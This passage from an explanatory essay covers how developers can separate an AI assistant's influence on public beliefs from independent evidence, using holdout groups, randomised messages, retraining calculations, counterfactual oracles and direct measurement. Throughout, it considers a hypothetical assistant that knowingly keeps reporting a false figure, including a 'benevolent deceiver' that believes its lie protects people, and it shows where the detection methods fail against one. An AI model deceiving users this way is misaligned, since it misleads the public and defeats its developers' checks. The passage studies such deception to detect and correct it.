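A deceiver's confidence doesn't show that its evidence is better, either. The assistant that believed 20% had also relied on a study rather than public opinion, and it would have defended its lie in the same way as an assistant that knew the right answer.

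## How a system can separate its own influence from independent evidence

In the gene example, the assistant says that 60% of people carry the gene, and the average answer in a survey is 57%. The developers can't work out the influence weight from these two numbers alone. They also have to see what people say when the message is different.

The message also has to differ between people for reasons unrelated to the fact. Suppose the assistant says 60 to people with affected relatives and 20 to everyone else. The first group will give higher survey answers, but they would probably have done so without the assistant, because they have seen the gene in their own families. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, warn that a good predictive model makes such comparisons worse, because it sorts people into groups that differ. If a coin toss decides who hears 60 and who hears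 20, the two groups are alike on average, and any large difference between their answers must come from the message.

Some companies already collect this kind of data. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) uses records from the travel site Expedia, which listed hotels in random order in about 30% of searches. In the other searches, Expedia put the hotels it considered most relevant at the top, so people might have clicked on them because of their position or their relevance. In the random lists, a hotel's position was unrelated to its relevance.

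### Withholding the message

The simplest variation is for developers to give some people no message. These people form a *holdout group*, whose beliefs can serve as a comparison.

Suppose the developers choose 100 people at random before the assistant first answers the question about the gene, and make sure it never gives them a figure. Their answers average 30. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the standard error is 2.5 points and the margin of error is about 5. Everyone else's answers average 57, so the influence weight is (57 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30) = 0.9.

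This small group is very informative. Developers who instead surveyed people who had heard the message, and subtracted its effect, would need 10,000 respondents for the same precision. (This assumes that the assistant's influence doesn't reduce the random variation in people's answers.)

But people talk to each other, so the holdout group may hear the assistant's figure second-hand. If its members give that figure a weight of 0.5, they average 45. The developers would then estimate the independent evidence at 45 and the influence weight at (57 − 45) ÷ (60 − 45) = 0.8. A larger holdout group wouldn't help, because its members would also average 45.

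*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains that when people influence each other, changing the prediction for one person has a different effect from changing it for everyone. In the example, the assistant has moved its users by 27 points in all, but the comparison shows only the 12 points that come from hearing the assistant directly.

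A leaky holdout is still useful if the assistant reports its estimates honestly. If developers retrained the assistant only on the holdout's answers, its error would halve each round, with its estimate falling from 60 to 45, then to 37.5, and so on. Retraining on the full survey would remove only a tenth of the error each round. If the assistant keeps falsely reporting 60, however, the holdout's answers stay at 45.

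Developers can reduce how much of the message leaks to people meant not to hear it by withholding it from whole towns, where few of their friends or relatives will have heard it. This makes the estimate less precise, because a town may be unusual. If the averages of different towns typically vary by 5 points, surveying 2,000 people in one town gives a standard error of about 5 points, twice that of surveying 100 people scattered across the country. Surveying 100 people in each of 20 randomly chosen towns lowers the standard error to about 1.25 points.

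They can also vary how many people in a town get the message. Suppose members of the holdout average 45 in towns where nearly everyone else gets it, and 37.5 in towns where half do. A straight line through these results gives an estimate of 30 for a town where nobody does. But the relationship may not be a straight line, for example if a rumour spreads only once enough people repeat it.

Starting a holdout late is another problem, because the people in it may already have heard the figure for years. Most of that influence may fade. If a weight of 0.9 shrank in the same proportion as the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues remeasured after several months, a new holdout would average about 34 by then, close to 30. This assumes that nobody reminds the people in it of the figure in the meantime.

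### Consent, and the trouble with exempting people from a lie

Withholding an answer can harm someone who needed it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang mention concerns about users' welfare, and that companies want to protect the value of their service. In lending, randomising predictions would mean charging people random interest rates to see who repays, which regulations prevent.

Asking for consent helps, but it can spoil the experiment. If the developers tell a woman that they are withholding the assistant's answer about this gene, she may look it up elsewhere. They could instead ask people to agree in advance that the assistant will leave some non-urgent factual questions unanswered for a few months, without saying which ones. People who agree may differ from people who refuse, so the developers should choose the holdout at random from those who agree and compare it with the others who agreed.

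A holdout is harder for a deceiver to run, because it has to leave some people undeceived. Those people will go on saying 30 while their neighbours say 57, and a journalist who notices may ask why. Somebody also has to keep a list of the people to exempt, and the list could leak. And a benevolent deceiver believes the lie protects people, so it would think it was leaving the holdout in danger. The developers could test that belief by having the assistant tell some people an honest figure and checking whether they ignored the risk.

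### Testing for influence

Outsiders can run experiments on a system they don't control. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much search engines steer their users. More than 80 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random, and the researchers collected about 57,000 searches over five months. When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, its clicks fell by 42%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half, and combining a lower rank with adverts or shopping boxes reduced them by 66%.

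The paper treats these figures as lower bounds on Google's *performative power*, the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by acting differently. They are lower bounds because an experiment can try only a few alternatives, and Google could do much more than swap two results. Researchers could study an AI assistant in the same way, using a browser extension that hid the assistant's figure for the gene in some conversations. They would also have to survey the participants afterwards, because beliefs, unlike clicks, can't be recorded in the browser.

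Gower-Winter and Krempl calculate how many people such a test needs when the outcome is a yes or a no. They assign predictions at random, which developers can do while collecting their first data, before they release a model. If a share α₀ of people say yes after one message and a share α₁ after another, the number needed in each group is about

*N* = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] ÷ [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

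Here 3.84 is the usual threshold for statistical significance in a chi-squared test. Suppose the question is whether more than half of people carry the gene. Each group needs about 190 people if the message raises the share who say yes from 50% to 60%, and about 19,200 if it raises the share only to 51%. At these sizes a typical result only just reaches significance, so about half of all tests would miss the effect. Doubling the sizes raises the chance of detection to about 80%.

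Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their method on data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right. Position affected clicks in the men's data, but so weakly that the method detected the effect in only 52% of samples of 100,000. They found no effect in the women's data.

Failing to detect influence doesn't prove that there was none. Suppose the assistant's message moves half the population 10 points towards the view it expresses, and the other half distrusts the assistant and moves 10 points away. The average doesn't change, so a test that compares averages finds no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can establish influence but can't rule it out when people respond differently from one another.

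### Recovering the evidence from two retrainings

Developers may be able to avoid experiments if retraining has already changed the assistant's message. Hardt shows that two retrainings are enough in principle. In the gene example, the honest assistant first says 60, then 57, then 54.3. Its message fell by 3 points, and the next survey average fell by 2.7, so

*w* = (54.3 − 57) ÷ (57 − 60) = 0.9,

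*s* = (57 − 0.9 × 60) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30.

The developers can then set the assistant's answer to 30 in one step, whereas ordinary retraining would take 22 rounds to remove 90% of the error.

The calculation is very sensitive to noise. If the second survey averages 54.2 instead of 54.3, the estimate of the independent evidence falls from 30 to 15. To match the 2.5-point standard error from 100 people the assistant hadn't influenced, each survey would need about 1.8 million respondents. Hardt's full formula can average out some of the noise by pooling many questions, but only if the assistant has the same weight on all of them. It can also give a separate weight for each question, but then it loses the benefit of pooling.

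The method fails if the message doesn't change. If an assistant always says 60, the survey average is 57 every time, and the formula for *w* becomes zero divided by zero. A developer who used the assistant's private beliefs instead of its messages would wrongly conclude that the lie had no influence. Those beliefs go from 20 to 57 and stay there, so the formula gives a weight of zero and independent evidence of 57.

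The same thing can happen with an honest assistant. If people start each round from what they already believe, its answers fall from 60 to 57 and stay there, and the formula again gives a weight of zero.

It also fails if influence changes over time, as Hardt points out. Suppose the weight rises from 0.9 to 0.92 between the two surveys because more people use the assistant. The second survey then averages 54.84, and the formula gives a weight of 0.72 and independent evidence of about 49, so the assistant appears to have lost influence when it has gained some. A change in the independent evidence also distorts the result. If the weight stays at 0.9 but new studies raise the independent evidence from 30 to 31 before the second survey, the formula estimates that evidence at 37.5.

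Larger and simultaneous changes in the message would solve most of these problems. Suppose the assistant says 60 to a random half of its users and 40 to the other half, and the surveys average 57 and 39. With about 25,000 people in each half, the resulting estimate has a standard error of 2.5. With messages of 60 and 20, about 6,250 people in each half give the same precision. Surveying both groups at the same time removes the problem of drift, but the groups may still talk to each other. The main objection is that the assistant gives at least one group a false answer. This is easier to defend if the developers don't know which answer is closer to the truth.

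### Learning from records of past predictions

A company usually has records of what its model predicted and what happened next. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang ask when these records are enough to show how a prediction affects the outcome. They train a second model to predict the outcome from a person's characteristics and the prediction they received. If this works, developers can estimate what would have happened under a different prediction.

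Giving a second model the first model's prediction as an input, alongside the characteristics the prediction was based on, generally doesn't separate the prediction's influence from theirs. A standard model always gives the same prediction for the same characteristics, so nobody can tell from the data which of the two produced the outcome. The second model may then attribute everything to the prediction. In experiments based on American census data, adding the prediction as an input made the second model worse at forecasting the effects of a new model than leaving it out.

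The paper proves that three features of the first model can solve the problem:

- *Randomness.* The first model sometimes gives different predictions to people with the same characteristics. Developers can estimate the effect of any prediction that a person had some chance of receiving. In the experiments, even a small amount of noise was enough.
- *Complexity.* The first model follows a more complicated pattern than the outcome would have followed without it. Suppose people with *x* affected relatives would say 20 + 10*x* on their own, and the assistant tells them 20 + 10*x*². If their answers average 20 + 5*x* + 5*x*², the squared term must come from the assistant, and its size gives a weight of 0.5.
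- *Categories.* The first model gives only a few possible answers. Suppose the assistant calls a medicine "dangerous" for a patient whose calculated risk is above 5 in 1,000 and "safe" otherwise. Patients at 4.9 and 5.1 are almost alike, so a sudden difference between their beliefs must come from the label.

Language models have an advantage here because they usually choose their words partly at random. An assistant may tell one user "about 55%" and another "roughly 65%" in reply to the same question. If the developers keep the conversations and later survey the same users, they have a small natural experiment.

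The other two conditions depend on assumptions that the data may not support. If people's own estimates also rise faster with each extra relative, the developers will mistake some of that curve for the assistant's influence. Comparing patients on either side of a cutoff shows the label's effect near the cutoff, which may differ from its effect on someone with a risk of 1 in 1,000. The paper therefore recommends the method only for small changes to a model.

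Results can be uncertain in practice, as they are for Wisconsin's schools. Farina and Perdomo reported a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff for extra help. But *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises a study of the state's early-warning scores that found no effect, although the scores predicted graduation accurately. The findings may differ because any effect is too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

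These methods require developers to record each prediction alongside its outcome, and few public datasets include both. Surveys of the general public are even less suitable because they don't link respondents to their conversations with an assistant. Linking them would require the respondents' permission and would still miss people who heard the assistant's claims from someone else.

### Answers that nobody reads

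A holdout always hides the message from some people, but a system can instead hide it from everyone some of the time. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) used this idea in its proposal for a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, and the proposal was meant to stop a very capable one from manipulating people through its answers.

Each time someone asks the oracle a question, it writes down its answer, and a random process decides whether anyone will see it. Usually people read the answer, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally the process "erases" the answer, so nobody sees it. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for how accurate the hidden answer was. The oracle doesn't know in advance which case it is in. It can earn a reward only if nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to predict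 what will happen if nobody reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict the profits almost perfectly when nobody read its predictions, but it remained wrong when people did. A system retrained on the outcomes people had influenced would end up predicting 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be correct, but people would learn much less about the company from it.

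*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The oracle's reward depends only on a world in which nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by changing the actual world.

For the gene, the developers would have to keep the assistant's answer from everyone until they had surveyed the public. If they did this before the assistant had ever answered the question, the survey would average 30, and the assistant would not have influenced it even indirectly. If the assistant had been answering 60 for years, hiding its latest answer would remove little of its influence. The developers could instead withhold its answers to a random 1% of new questions and train it on those questions, hoping that what it learned would carry over to the others.

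Erasure has to be complete. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first could then predict the effect of the second one's answer. Someone also has to find out the real outcome. If the question is whether a treatment works, doctors must test the treatment when the answer is erased. A survey would reward the oracle for predicting popular opinion, even if that opinion were wrong.

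*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasure happens only in the model the AI uses for planning, so users can read every answer. But the AI needs an accurate model of what would happen if they didn't, and it can't learn this just by observing people who have already read its answers.

### Old data, labels and discounts

Material from before the assistant's release can't contain its influence. A survey from that time would average 30, whatever the influence weight is today. For web pages, developers should use the date an archive saved a copy, because the owner may have edited the page after publishing it.

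Old data can also steady later training by adding a fixed share of independent evidence to every round. Suppose the old survey makes up a tenth of each training set and new surveys make up the rest. With a weight of 0.9, each round multiplies the error by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so after ten rounds the assistant would believe 33.6, compared with 40.5 on new surveys alone. This would work even if the assistant had complete influence, though more slowly. It helps little against a maintained lie, because a tenth at 30 and nine tenths at 57 average 54.3.

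Old data becomes outdated as the world changes. An archive from 2020 may still be accurate about the share of people who carry a gene, but it contains nothing about a medicine that came out in 2025. If the assistant had complete influence over people's beliefs and the archive were the developers' only independent source, the assistant would eventually repeat what people believed in 2020.

Provenance labels, which record where text came from, can help with newer material. Huang and colleagues showed that models can learn to use labels that a researcher supplies. But a label has to trace a claim back to whoever made the original observation, not just record whether a person or an AI wrote the page. For the figure in the charity leaflet, the charity, the newspaper and the physiotherapist would each have to record their source. If each does so 80% of the time, developers can trace the whole chain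 only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

Where they can't trace claims, developers can discount sources that may share an origin. A standard formula says that if the errors of any two reports have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* reports are worth only

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a survey of 1,000 people is worth about 10 independent reports. This makes the developers much less confident, but it doesn't move the average. They would now estimate that 57% of people carry the gene, with a margin of error of about 16 points, and the correct figure of 30% would still be well outside that range. A discount based on how much people's errors vary doesn't allow for a message that pushes everyone the same way.

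### Measuring the fact itself

DNA tests can settle the question about the gene without any estimate of the assistant's influence. To test the medicine, researchers would need volunteers to take it under close supervision. Among 1,000 volunteers, they would expect about 2 cases of serious liver damage if the risk is 2 in 1,000, and about 10 if the assistant's figure of 10 in 1,000 is right. Four or fewer cases would be strong evidence against that figure, because the chance of so few would be about 3% if it were right. But people who believe the warning may refuse to volunteer, and an ethics committee that believes it may refuse to approve the trial. The researchers would also need a control group if some patients develop liver damage without taking the medicine.

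*Statistical Inference under Performativity* studies prediction-powered inference when predictions themselves affect the data. This method combines a small set of measured cases with a much larger set of model predictions. Suppose an assistant predicts from medical records how likely each of 100,000 people is to carry the gene, and its predictions average 60%. Researchers also test 250 people, for whom the predictions average 60% but only 30% are carriers. They subtract the 30-point difference from the average prediction for all 100,000. If the assistant is wrong about the general level but good at telling who is more likely to be a carrier, the resulting estimate is more precise than one based on the 250 tests alone.

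Developers can't run a trial for every question an assistant answers, but they can check a random sample. If independent measurements show that 20 of 100 randomly chosen answers are wrong, the error rate among all the answers they sampled from is probably between 12% and 28%. The sample has to come from questions whose answers someone can check by measurement, so the result may not apply to other questions.

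Measuring a fact can show that the public is wrong about it, but not how much of the error the assistant caused. If tests find 10% and the public believes the figure is 57%, the public is off by 47 points, and some of that gap may come from an older popular mistake.

### When the system reaches nearly everyone

The methods differ most when an assistant has so much influence that few people form their beliefs without it. The table ranks them, from strongest to weakest, by what they can establish in that case.

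| Method | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | The fact itself, whatever the influence | Questions that nobody can measure |
| Data from before release | What people believed without the system | New questions, and facts that have changed |
| Hiding an answer from everyone | What people believe about a new question | Answers that have already spread |
| Holdouts of whole towns, or varied messages | Much of the influence, and a rough estimate of the independent evidence | Contact between groups |
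| Holdouts of individuals | The influence of hearing the message directly | Second-hand influence |
| Two retrainings, or records of predictions | Both influence and independent evidence, in theory | Constant messages, noise and changing conditions |
| Provenance labels and discounts | That some reports are repeats | Recovering evidence that the repeats have replaced |

The order would be different for an assistant with little influence. At a weight of 0.26, holdouts leak less and subtracting a known message is fairly accurate, so developers may not need anything more expensive. (Slower updating and local systems can preserve independent evidence for longer, but they don't measure influence.)

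When the assistant's influence has a weight of 1, people's current beliefs contain no independent evidence, so no calculation can recover any. Developers must then measure the fact itself or rely on records of what people believed before the assistant influenced them. If neither is possible, they have no way to find out whether the assistant is right.

Much of this therefore depends on what developers do before release. They can survey a few hundred people, save copies of existing sources and choose a holdout at little cost. Once most people have heard the assistant's answer, it is too late to survey them, and a new holdout will consist mostly of people who have heard it.
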